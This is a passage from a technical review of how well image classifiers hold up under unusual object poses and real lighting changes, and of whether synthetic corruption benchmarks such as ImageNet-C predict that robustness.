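They also conclude that fine-tuning improves accuracy in the standard setting but reduces robustness. For pose, this is true if robustness means a small loss of accuracy on new poses, but not if it means accuracy on new poses itself, which if anything rose slightly. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on standard views from 72.3% to 82.7%. Subtracting the losses in the table gives an accuracy on new poses of 30.2% before fine-tuning and 32.7% after, so the loss grew only because accuracy on standard views rose more.

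More training data brought a similarly modest gain. Four of the model types came in two versions, one pretrained on the usual ImageNet photographs and the other on the full ImageNet collection. The larger collection reduced the average accuracy loss from new poses by about 3 points in both experiments. The accuracies on standard views are mostly multiples of 1/54, which suggests the researchers measured them on only 54 pictures at a time. A 3-point difference between models may therefore be partly chance, but a loss of 40 or 50 points is too large for chance to explain.

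CLIP also did poorly on new poses when it labelled the objects without further training. The accuracy of OpenAI's version fell from 30.1% on standard views to 16.0% on new poses, but only to 28.3% under coloured light. A version trained on two billion LAION pictures did no better on new poses, at 15.9%.

### The hardest angles

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on 27,540 renderings of 17 objects. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time when upright, then rotated each around one axis at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points compared with upright views. The best network, a large EfficientNet trained by the Noisy Student method on 300 million extra images, lost 14.5 points, and the worst lost 45.5.

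All the networks did worst on objects rotated by 90 degrees. A bus seen from directly above or below shows few of its usual identifying features, whereas an upside-down bus still shows its long side, wheels and windows. Some of the best network's errors were excusable, such as naming the wrong kind of shark because the hammerhead's head was out of sight, but others, such as mistaking a tank for a shield, were not.

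Rotation in depth was harder than rotation in the image plane for most networks, but only slightly. The small difference is a little surprising, because rotation in the image plane hides nothing. Because of the geometry, no edit to an image can produce a view rotated in depth, but the views an edit can produce aren't necessarily easy. A network that has seen almost no toppled chairs may fail on one even when all of its visible surface is familiar.

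Weaker networks did better when the object turned against an upright background than when the whole picture turned, presumably because the background still helped them identify the object. For the best networks the reverse was true, and they improved further when the background was plain grey. Abbas and Deny think the mismatch between an upside-down object and an upright scene causes these networks to make mistakes.

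They also tested combined changes. Turning the object around all three axes at once lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points, and changing its size as well brought the total loss to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, multiplying accuracy on rotated objects by accuracy on resized objects predicted accuracy on objects with both changes. For example, a network that recognises 70% of rotated objects and 80% of resized ones should recognise about 56% of objects with both changes. Real scenes often change in several ways at once, so losses that look tolerable in separate tests can combine into a serious one.

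Accuracy falls less on real footage than in the rendered tests. Abbas and Deny compared about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos in which people walk around everyday objects, with ImageNetV2 photographs of the same ten categories. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on the frames, and four networks trained on very large datasets did about equally well on both. Someone walking around a bench films its back and ends but seldom its underside, and the bench stays upright. The rendered tests give every angle equal weight, so they exaggerate how much accuracy a classifier would lose in ordinary use. They are more relevant to rare but important cases, such as an overturned vehicle on a road.

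### Training on turned objects

If pixel edits can't produce new poses, an alternative is to train on renderings that do. Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their 30 objects to the ImageNet training set, with 1,300 pictures per object, and trained a new AlexNet. They call this adversarial training, but the added pictures show poses that fooled a classifier and contain no tiny pixel perturbations. They then tested the network on random poses of the same 30 objects and of seven new objects from the same classes.

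| Median error on random poses | Ordinary AlexNet | Trained on turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 training objects | 99.7% | 6.7% |
| Seven new objects | 99.8% | 89.2% |

The network learned to recognise a particular school bus from almost any angle but learned much less about school buses in general. Even the gain of about 10 points on new objects may have little to do with pose. Alcorn and colleagues note that the network could have used the grey background to separate the renderings from ordinary photographs, then told the 30 objects apart by features other than shape.

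One object per class is also very little to learn from, and Alcorn and colleagues expected that many more would help. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues support this. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and tested it on new poses of unseen objects. When only 5% of the training objects were shown in varied poses, its accuracy was 33.3%, hardly better than with no variation. Accuracy rose to 62.6% when half of the objects were varied and to 67.5% when 95% were, an improvement far too large to be chance. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since these poses vary along a single scale of 101 steps, while Alcorn and colleagues allowed any combination of angles, distance and position.

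Varying only a few objects during training can reduce accuracy. The same ResNet-50 was about 77% accurate under coloured light when it had trained only on the standard colour, but 48.5% accurate when 5% of the training objects had appeared under varied light. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as overfitting. The network may learn to associate an unusual colour with the few objects it has seen that way, much as AlexNet may have used the grey background.

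Pose training also carries over poorly from one class to another. Seeing many chairs from every side, for example, helps a network with new chairs and perhaps with stools, but not with teapots. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the poses of some objects in half of the classes and showed the other classes only in the standard pose. In those other classes, the average pose gap was 60 points, compared with 50 for networks that had seen no variation. Only classes very similar to the varied ones did noticeably better.

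### How people compare

Some views are so uninformative that nobody could name the object, so a fair test needs a human baseline. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects without a background, in upright and rotated poses, and gave people and models the same choice between two labels. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw it for 150. Visual noise followed each picture to interrupt further processing. All 24 people later answered again with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture.

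| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

On rotated objects, the five vision networks scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing, although all of them had trained on large image collections and almost never failed on upright views. People with unlimited time were not affected by the rotation at all, so the pictures contained enough information and the networks failed to use it.

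The test is harder for networks than a random sample of poses would be. Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the rotated pictures because the Noisy Student network, the most robust in the earlier study by Abbas and Deny, had misclassified them. They left that network out of the comparison, but the other five tend to make the same mistakes. The five averaged 54.2% accuracy on the pictures Noisy Student had misclassified and 80.0% on the rest. Ollikka and colleagues estimate that Noisy Student fails on 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups accordingly would raise the five networks' average to about 76%, still far below the human score.

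When people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, they made about as many mistakes as the networks, but on different pictures. Most people recognised a rotated stretcher that every network mistook for a matchstick, probably because the stretcher has thin legs. The networks did better on jellyfish, which have a distinctive surface pattern but an outline that resembles a lampshade's. Ollikka and colleagues infer that networks rely on details and people on overall structure. This agrees with the earlier finding that ImageNet models favour texture over shape, but the inference rests on looking through examples. A proper test would change the objects' texture and shape separately.

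The extra time people need may mean that the brain gathers evidence gradually, or that it passes signals back and forth between areas, which the five vision networks can't do. Gemini 1.5's results don't resolve this question, because too little is known about how Google trained it. Gemini might reason about the two labels it was offered, or its training data might have included more rotated objects. The data might even have included some of the three-dimensional models, which were available online.

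In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro nearly matched people on a two-choice test of unusual poses, while Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, no better than guessing. These are the newest models in any of the five studies, and their makers have since replaced them several times. Current systems may therefore no longer fail on unusual poses, but the success of two models on such a test is not enough to show that the problem is solved.

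### Whether corruption training helps

None of these studies directly tested whether synthetic robustness helps with pose. Such a test would measure the effective robustness of corruption-trained or adversarially trained models on new poses. Alcorn and colleagues used ordinary classifiers and one detector, and Deitke and colleagues used only CLIP models. Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Ollikka and colleagues included a model known to have had such training. Abbas and Deny compared their 38 networks by architecture, training data and training objective, but their main results don't compare corruption-trained or adversarially trained networks separately.

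In their tests, the Noisy Student networks, which had trained on photographs that a program had rotated, sheared and otherwise edited, were very robust to rotation of the whole picture. They were less robust to an object turning within an upright scene, and even less robust to rotation in depth. This is indirect evidence that the robustness gained from rotated photographs carried over only partly, even to the kind of pose change that the edit imitates almost exactly.

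Ibrahim and colleagues varied one factor while training networks and tested them on the others. Varying the object's position made networks more robust to coloured light, and vice versa, but varying other factors did little for robustness to pose changes. Of these factors, pixel edits imitate position and light colour best, so the result gives some reason to doubt that training on edits would help with turned objects. It agrees with the near-zero correlation on ObjectNet and the lack of any special benefit on clothes seen from the front. However, these networks were trained on rendered scenes with a moved object or a recoloured lamp, which differs from training on noise and blur.

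The missing experiment would take little work because Abbas and Deny have published their renderings and code. Researchers could run the models from the testbed of Taori and colleagues on the rotated objects and see whether any score above the trend. The upright renderings would serve as a control, since a model trained on strange-looking images might just be better at recognizing objects in computer graphics.

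## Changes of lighting tested directly

Turning an object in depth can't be reproduced by editing its photograph. Light can change in ways that an edit reproduces fairly well and in ways that it can't, and the simplest model of how a surface reflects light shows the difference. A matte surface, such as paper or unvarnished wood, looks equally bright from every direction, and the brightness a camera records from it is

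$$v = r\,L\cos\theta$$

Here $r$ is the surface's reflectance (the share of light it sends back), $L$ is the strength of the light, and $\theta$ is the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp.

### Dimming a lamp and moving it

One example is a card folded down the middle so that its halves face directions 60 degrees apart. The left half is light grey, with a reflectance of 0.8, and the right half is darker, at 0.4.

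| Lamp | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the right half, strength 100 | 0.8 × 100 × 0.5 = 40 | 0.4 × 100 × 1 = 40 |
| Same place, strength 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Facing the left half, strength 100 | 0.8 × 100 × 1 = 80 | 0.4 × 100 × 0.5 = 20 |

Dimming the lamp halves both values and leaves the ratio between them at 1. Moving it makes the left half four times as bright as the right. (Cameras put these values through a curve before storing them, but the curve is the same for every pixel, so equal values stay equal.)

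The two halves are identical in the first row, so an edit that depends only on a pixel's value, such as a change of brightness or contrast, gives both the same new value. It cannot produce the 80 and 20 of the last row. To do that, a program would need information about which way each half faces. Simulating a change of lighting is easier than simulating a change of pose, because moving a lamp doesn't bring any hidden surface into view, but it still requires information about the object's shape.

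Real scenes have effects that the formula leaves out. Where an object blocks the lamp, the surface behind it gets only stray light, and the edge of that shadow moves with the lamp. Highlights on shiny surfaces also move. A coloured lamp has a different $L$ for red, green and blue, so it scales the three colour values by different factors.

### The brightness corruption and real light

The brightness corruption in ImageNet-C is much simpler. It converts the picture into hue, saturation and value (roughly, how bright a pixel is), adds the same amount to every pixel's value, and caps the result at the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the amount runs from 0.1 at the lowest severity to 0.5 at the highest. All five severities make the picture brighter, so a good score is no evidence that a model works on darker pictures.

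The closest real equivalent is an overexposed photograph, in which the palest areas also wash out to white, but the match is imperfect. Doubling the exposure doubles the light recorded from every surface, so surfaces at 0.1 and 0.4 go to 0.2 and 0.8, and the ratio between them stays at 4. Adding 0.2, as the edit does, gives 0.3 and 0.6, which reduces the ratio to 2. The edit also doesn't change hue, move shadows or add noise.

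Photographs taken in the dark look grainy because of noise. Light arrives as separate photons, and a pixel that collects $N$ of them varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one shot to the next. With 10,000 photons that is 1% of the signal, but with 100 it is 10%. A camera that amplifies a weak signal also amplifies this variation, so the result can be as bright as a daytime photograph but much grainier. The noise corruptions in ImageNet-C therefore imitate low light better than the brightness corruption does.

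Cameras also adjust automatically to the light, so a dim room doesn't necessarily produce a dark picture. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes tests of a robot arm in a room where the light fell to less than a tenth of its usual level. The average brightness of the front camera's picture changed by only 3%, although the wrist camera's picture became 19% darker. The four control programs tested showed no detectable loss of success, though the experiment could not exclude a loss of ten points. These programs steer a robot, but an image classifier using the same camera would have received the same corrected images.

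### ImageNet photographed again from a screen

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) changed the light and the camera instead of digitally altering the images. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes on a large screen in a blacked-out room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

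For half of the originals, which form the test set, the photographs used 27 manual camera settings that combine three levels each of ISO (how strongly the sensor amplifies the light), shutter speed and aperture (the width of the lens opening). Five more shots used automatic exposure, where the camera chooses the settings.

The lamps mattered much less than the camera settings. With automatic exposure, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 34.4% of the pictures correctly with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off, compared with 86.3% of the originals. With the lamps on or off, its accuracy averaged about 79% across its five best manual settings and about 5% across its five worst. The lamps can matter more when the camera doesn't adjust, and they changed one model's accuracy by up to 18.2 points at a single manual setting. But the pictures were shown on a screen, which gives off its own light, so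 a ceiling lamp has little influence on how they look.

Automatic exposure did surprisingly badly, given that cameras are supposed to handle changes in lighting. Baek and colleagues argue that it is designed to produce pictures people like, which are not always the ones a model classifies best. ResNet-50 correctly classified some pictures so pale that a person would struggle to make out the object. A bright screen in a dark room might also distort the camera's light meter reading, in which case the effect would be smaller in an ordinary scene.

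### Printed pictures under six lamp settings

Baek and colleagues acknowledged that photographing a screen misses how light falls on real objects that don't emit light, and suggested using real objects or prints. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the 1,000 test photographs on A4 sheets of PVC, fixed each in turn to a board 28 centimetres from the camera, and lit it with two lamps in six combinations of strength and direction. They call the resulting set of 192,000 images ImageNet-ES Diverse. The table gives accuracy on both sets. Its manual columns average over all 27 camera settings.

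| Model | Originals | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Prints, automatic | Prints, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 87.0% | 53.2% | 61.4% | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 21.9% | 14.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1% | 62.0% | 66.3% | 33.6% | 21.4% |
| SwinV2-B, a transformer | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
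| OpenCLIP, base size | 94.3% | 66.1% | 71.3% | 38.8% | 24.5% |
| DINOv2, largest size | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

The manual averages for prints are low partly because many of the pictures are close to black. With one of the fastest shutter settings, a ResNet-18 scored 0.6%, while guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%. No training method can recover an object from a picture with almost no light, so the automatic column is the fairer test.

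Baek and colleagues developed Lens to find better camera settings for a given model. It takes the picture with all 27 settings and keeps the picture on which the model is most confident. For the prints, this raised average accuracy over twelve models from 34.2% with automatic exposure to 59.8%. Most of that gain doesn't depend on adapting to each picture, because the single setting that worked best on average over both datasets reached 58.3%. Adapting helped much more on the screen pictures, where Lens reached 85.6% and the fixed setting 73.4%. However, they picked the fixed setting using the correct labels, which nobody has in ordinary use.

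Lighting explains only part of the accuracy lost on prints. If someone who knew the right answer picked the best of the 27 shots of each picture, the ordinary ResNet-50 would still reach only 63.1%, 23 points below its score on the originals, even though at least one of the shots is presumably well exposed. Printing a picture and photographing it at close range probably changes its colours and fine detail in ways that the camera settings can't undo.

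The six lamp settings are also a weaker test of lighting direction than one might expect. A flat sheet faces the same way all over, so $\theta$ in the formula is nearly the same at every point, and moving the lamp mostly brightens or dims the whole picture. The shadows in the photograph are printed, so they do not move. Consistent with this, the augmented ResNet-50 scored between 63.9% and 66.5% on the pictures that Lens selected under three quite different lamp settings. Both datasets test exposure, sensor noise and re-photographing under real light, but neither includes relit objects.

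### Whether training on edited images helped

These datasets allow a direct test of whether robustness to synthetic changes in exposure and noise carries over to real ones, but Baek and colleagues made two comparisons and got opposite answers. In the first, they took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the 1,000 original images used to make the validation half of ImageNet-ES, with different kinds of editing.

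| Further training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus simple colour edits | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, half of the pictures from ImageNet-ES | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on corrupted images by 5.7 points over the simple colour edits but lowered it on the real photographs by 1.3 points. Baek and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier work. Training on other pictures from ImageNet-ES raised accuracy by about six points, but those pictures were taken in the same room, with the same lamps and camera, as the test pictures.

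The second comparison is between fully trained models. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues released, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, beats the ordinary ResNet-50 by 21 points on the screen pictures with automatic exposure and by almost 19 on the prints, but by only one point on the originals. The larger ResNet-152, trained without these augmentations, beats the ordinary ResNet-50 by 9 points on the screen pictures and 4 on the prints. On the prints, the augmented ResNet-50 also beats SwinV2-B, which is almost five points more accurate on the originals. Higher standard accuracy therefore doesn't explain the augmented model's gains, and its $\tau$ and $\rho$ are both positive.

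Baek and colleagues list the released network as pretrained on the full ImageNet, so extra data might account for some of its lead. The listing may be an error, because Hendrycks and colleagues had tested pretraining on the full ImageNet and the two augmentation methods as separate alternatives. If it is an error, a small network trained on only the usual photographs comes within three points of the base OpenCLIP model on the prints, even though that model was trained on two billion web pictures.

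The first comparison is better controlled, but its further training used only 1,000 photographs. That may teach a network to handle the particular edits without changing much else, while full training uses more than a million photographs with edited surfaces. The gap between the finished models is also too large and too consistent over two datasets to dismiss. Heavy augmentation therefore probably helps with real changes in exposure and noise, provided the network trains with it from the start. Results from more than one such network would make the case stronger, and neither study reports results for adversarially trained networks.

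### Moving the lamp around a three-dimensional object

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues used computer graphics to relight objects. They rendered about half a million images from 40 three-dimensional models in each of 11 categories. Each image had a random camera position and one to four lamps of random position, size and colour. Every object had the same plain material and background, so a network could rely only on shape and shading.

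They trained several networks on these images. Then, starting from new images that a network classified correctly, they searched for a nearby camera position or lighting arrangement that made the network fail. The search tries random variations, keeps the most damaging ones, and samples the next round near them.

| Network | Camera: errors found | Camera: average change | Light: errors found | Light: average change |
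|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71% | 1.8% | 42% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 58% | 1.8% | 36% | 5.4% |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.3% | 40% | 7.0% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 53% | 2.2% | 25% | 6.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 85% | 1.3% | 65% | 4.6% |

The changes are percentages of the range over which the camera or light could vary. Camera and light percentages are not strictly comparable because they measure different quantities. Still, for all seven networks that Madan and colleagues tested, the search found errors more often by moving the camera than by changing the light, and with a smaller percentage change.

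The anti-aliased network uses a low-pass filter against small shifts, as do many of the models in the testbed of Taori and colleagues. Compared with the plain ResNet-18, it cut the errors found by moving the camera from 71% to 45%, but those found by changing the light only from 42% to 40%. This is limited evidence that a defence designed for edits to 2D images does little against changes in a lamp's position or colour. However, the truly shift-invariant network, which has a similar purpose, reduced the lighting errors to 25%, so the evidence is mixed.

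These figures are for the worst lighting a search could find, and an ordinary change of lamp would cause far fewer errors. The networks were also not especially accurate to begin with. The plain ResNet-18 correctly classified 75% of new images of the objects it had trained on, which left many errors for a search to find. But it had trained on every kind of light in the test and could still fail after a small change, which suggests that varied lighting in the training data is not a complete remedy. Madan and colleagues also repeated the search on real ImageNet photographs, using a program that estimates how a scene looks from a slightly different position. The program can't change the lighting, so this part of their work tests only changes to the camera.

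### Relighting and low-light tests from 2025 and 2026

Programs that relight photographs now let researchers test models trained on ordinary pictures. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) describe a scene's light as several lamps, each with a position in the picture, a strength and a radius. They give this description and the photograph to IC-Light, an image generator made for relighting, which redraws the scene with new shading. They then use the same type of search as Madan and colleagues to find the lamp settings that most lower CLIP's confidence in the correct label. Two penalties keep the lamps apart and the new picture similar to the original.

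Liu and colleagues report that the relit pictures significantly degrade the performance of CLIP and several models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA-1.6 and BLIP-2. This shows that some lighting can harm it, but not how common such lighting is. The generator also has to estimate the object's shape and may alter the object while repainting it, so some of the errors could come from those alterations rather than the lighting.

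Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, compared training on physically simulated lighting with training on simple image edits. They rendered about 100,000 views of a virtual house, each under a default light and nine other realistic ones, and trained a ResNet-50 on them without labels. Their method adds a second task, recognising which images share the same lighting. With simulated lighting, this task raised ImageNet accuracy from 20.2% to 21.7%. When they imitated the lighting by editing brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma, the gain was only about 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

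They conclude that such edits are a limited approximation of real light, as the formula would suggest. But the experiments with edits and with simulated light used different versions of the ImageNet test, so their results can't be compared directly. On ExDark, a collection of real photographs taken in poor light, the second task raised accuracy at naming objects only from 28.7% to 28.9%, and accuracy at naming the type of lighting from 50.1% to 52.8%. Both networks had trained on the simulated light, so this comparison doesn't show whether simulated light prepares a network for real darkness better than simple edits do.

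A more specialised approach learns the edit from real photographs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test with pictures of German traffic signs in ten classes, divided into dark ones taken at night and bright ones taken by day. Ordinary classifiers were right about half the time. A separate network learned to turn the dark pictures into realistic bright ones, and classifiers trained with its help did 10 to 20% better. Unlike a standard corruption, this approach needs photographs from both conditions.

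Some benchmarks still omit changes of lighting. *CNS-Bench*, for example, uses an image generator to produce realistic changes of gradually increasing strength, but its 14 shifts cover only eight artistic styles and six kinds of weather.

### Lighting compared with blur and pose

Real blur is the clearest case of training on edited images helping with a related real change, while there is little sign that it helped with pose. Exposure and low-light noise are more like blur than pose. They affect the whole picture much as some corruptions do, and the augmented ResNet-50 gained about 19 and 21 points on the re-photographed pictures with automatic exposure, compared with 7 on blurry ones. There is little reason to attribute these gains to the brightness corruption, because neither AugMix nor DeepAugment trains on it, and robustness to it was not reliably related to robustness on the natural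 test sets.

Changing the direction of the light is more like changing the pose, because the effects of both depend on the object's shape and no uniform edit to the image can imitate either. It seems to do less harm, though. The search by Madan and colleagues found fewer errors by changing the light than by moving the camera, and in the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues a coloured spotlight lowered accuracy far less than a new pose did, although that spotlight never moved. None of these studies compares corruption-trained networks with ordinary ones on real objects under a moving lamp. DeepAugment might help there, because a network that ignores odd surface patterns may also ignore some shadows, but a hard shadow can look like part of an object's outline, so it might not.

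## Can a better synthetic test predict real-world robustness?

Uniform edits can't move a lamp or turn a chair, but synthetic tests can use other kinds of edits. The weak correlations in the 2020 testbed came mostly from averages over corruptions not chosen to match a particular real change, so they may show only that a plain average over pixel edits predicts badly. Taori and colleagues found that some single corruptions predict better than others and called a finer analysis an important direction for future work. Researchers have since tried choosing corruptions more carefully, basing edits on the shape of the scene, and rendering or generating test images from scratch.

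### What a proxy would have to show

A synthetic test is a *proxy* for a real change if its scores can stand in for a test on real photographs. Evidence for that needs to meet three conditions:

- The comparison is with real photographs of the same factor, so that a lighting test is checked against changes of light and not against paintings.
- It uses effective robustness ($\rho$), because raw scores tend to rise together as models get more accurate.
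- It includes models that played no part in the design of the test.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give an idea of how much standard accuracy can inflate agreement between two scores. They measured 39 models on 23 robustness tests and on 19 new tasks, each learned from 1,000 examples. Average robustness correlated at 0.73 with average performance on the new tasks, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score. Any two measures that improve with accuracy could agree in the same way, though neither score here is a synthetic stand-in for the other.

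Checking a synthetic test on new models matters because anyone who tries thousands of combinations of corruptions will find some that match a given set of real scores by luck. The test is also most useful for judging new training methods, which may raise the synthetic score in ways that older methods did not.

### Choosing the corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 corruptions and asked which of them measure the same thing. Two corruptions overlap if training on one makes a network robust to the other. Write $R_c^m$ for the accuracy of network $m$ on images with corruption $c$, divided by its accuracy on clean images. Network $m_1$ has trained on corruption 1, $m_2$ on corruption 2, and $m_0$ on neither. The overlap is

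$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{m_0}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{m_0}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{m_0}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{m_0}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose training on corruption 2 raises $R_2$ from 0.4 to 0.8, while training on corruption 1 raises it only to 0.6. Training on corruption 1 then gives half of the possible gain on corruption 2. If training on corruption 2 gives 30% of the possible gain on corruption 1, the overlap is the average of the two fractions, 0.4.

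They sorted the 40 corruptions by their patterns of overlap and got six groups. Five have an obvious theme: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour. To check the groups, they measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost on each corruption. The losses had an average correlation of 0.67 for corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for corruptions in different groups. So even within synthetic tests, a model's score on blur is a poor predictor of its score on brightness.

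Laugros and colleagues then drew thousands of random sets of corruptions and compared the models' losses on each set with their losses on five natural test sets. Sets that covered more groups did better. With six corruptions in total, the average correlation was 0.668 when they came from two groups and 0.716 when they came from all six. Larger sets and equal numbers from each group also helped. The best design used three corruptions from every group, 18 in all:

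| Natural test set | Correlation with ImageNet-C | Average correlation with balanced sets of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Mean | 0.702 | 0.748 |

All of these figures are far higher than those in the 2020 testbed, where the correlation between corruptions and ObjectNet was about zero. Most of the difference probably arises because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which depends on standard accuracy. They write that this is fair because their models have comparable accuracy on clean images, but the models range from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on web pictures, and one is an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A weak model can lose more accuracy than a strong one on every test, which can raise the correlations between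 tests.

The improvement over ImageNet-C is also small. The mean correlation rose by less than 0.05, while with 21 models a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. Comparing the test sets on the same models is more precise than that interval implies, but probably not precise enough to confirm so small a gain. On ObjectNet, where pose varies, the new sets did no better than ImageNet-C.

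The six groups came from separately trained networks, so Laugros and colleagues did not fit them to the natural test sets. But they found the rules about number, balance and size on the same 21 models they used in the final comparison, so we can't tell from this study whether those rules would hold for other models.

Balance may also be the wrong goal for lighting. A broad set of corruptions suits a natural test set in which many things change together. If only the light changes, five of the six groups are mostly irrelevant, and a large improvement in robustness to lighting would raise the average score only slightly. It would make more sense to compare results on the lighting group alone with results on real photographs taken in different light.

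### Training edits that resemble the test

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that keeping the test corruptions out of training, the usual safeguard in corruption research, is not enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with AugMix-style blends of simple edits and tested them on motion blur. None of the edits was a blur, but the networks trained on geometric edits did much better than an ordinary network, while colour edits brought no gain. Averaging several sideways-shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred.

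To measure this kind of resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$. An edit $t$ is represented by the average change it makes to those numbers,

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[g(t(x)) - g(x)\right]$$

and the distance from a training method to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average $\bar f_c$ to the closest of many edits $a$ sampled from that method:

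$$d = \min_{a}\ \lVert f(a) - \bar f_c \rVert$$

They take the closest edit instead of the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples. When a network was trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

Mintun and colleagues computed this distance for 512 training methods, one for every subset of nine simple edits. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so methods whose edits came closer to a corruption generally did better on it. Brightness was an exception, which makes the distance less useful for studying lighting. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the classifier's features may not represent brightness well because it is a single property that varies a lot between ordinary pictures.

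They next built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like ImageNet-C, with severities set so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found the two benchmarks about equally hard (58.1% error on the old, 57.7% on the new). The set is called ImageNet-C-bar. The gains below are reductions in error compared with that ordinary network:

| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
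|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its own. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain these drops, because five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions. The averages also depend heavily on which corruptions they include. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would do no better than ordinary training.

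A method can therefore score high on ImageNet-C because it has made the network robust in general, or because its edits to the training images happen to resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Testing on a second set of dissimilar corruptions helps to tell which, although that set also consists of edited images. Siedel and colleagues, for example, test their 2025 method on small-image versions of ImageNet-C-bar as well as on the usual sets.

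Mintun and colleagues suggest that how closely the edits resemble the real changes could also explain why Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues reached different conclusions. This explanation fits the results on real blur and on clothes seen from the front, but Mintun and colleagues did not test it on real photographs. Their distance measure can't be applied to most real photographs because it compares each picture with its unedited original, and a photograph of a foggy street has no fog-free original. The ImageNet pictures that Baek and colleagues re-photographed do have originals, so one could use them to compute how close a given noise or brightness edit comes to a real change of exposure.

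### Edits that use the shape of the scene

Another approach is to make the edits themselves more realistic. In a real fog, the chair beside the camera stays clear while the wall at the far end of the room fades, but a uniform edit treats both alike. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, give each pixel its own amount of fog. If $R$ is the clean pixel, $A$ the light scattered by the fog, $d$ the distance to the surface and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog, the new pixel is

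$$I = R\,e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

In white fog with $A = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$ per metre, a dark surface with $R = 0.2$ has a pixel value of only 0.28 at 2 metres. An equally dark surface at 20 metres has a value of 0.71, and most of the light the camera records there comes from the fog.

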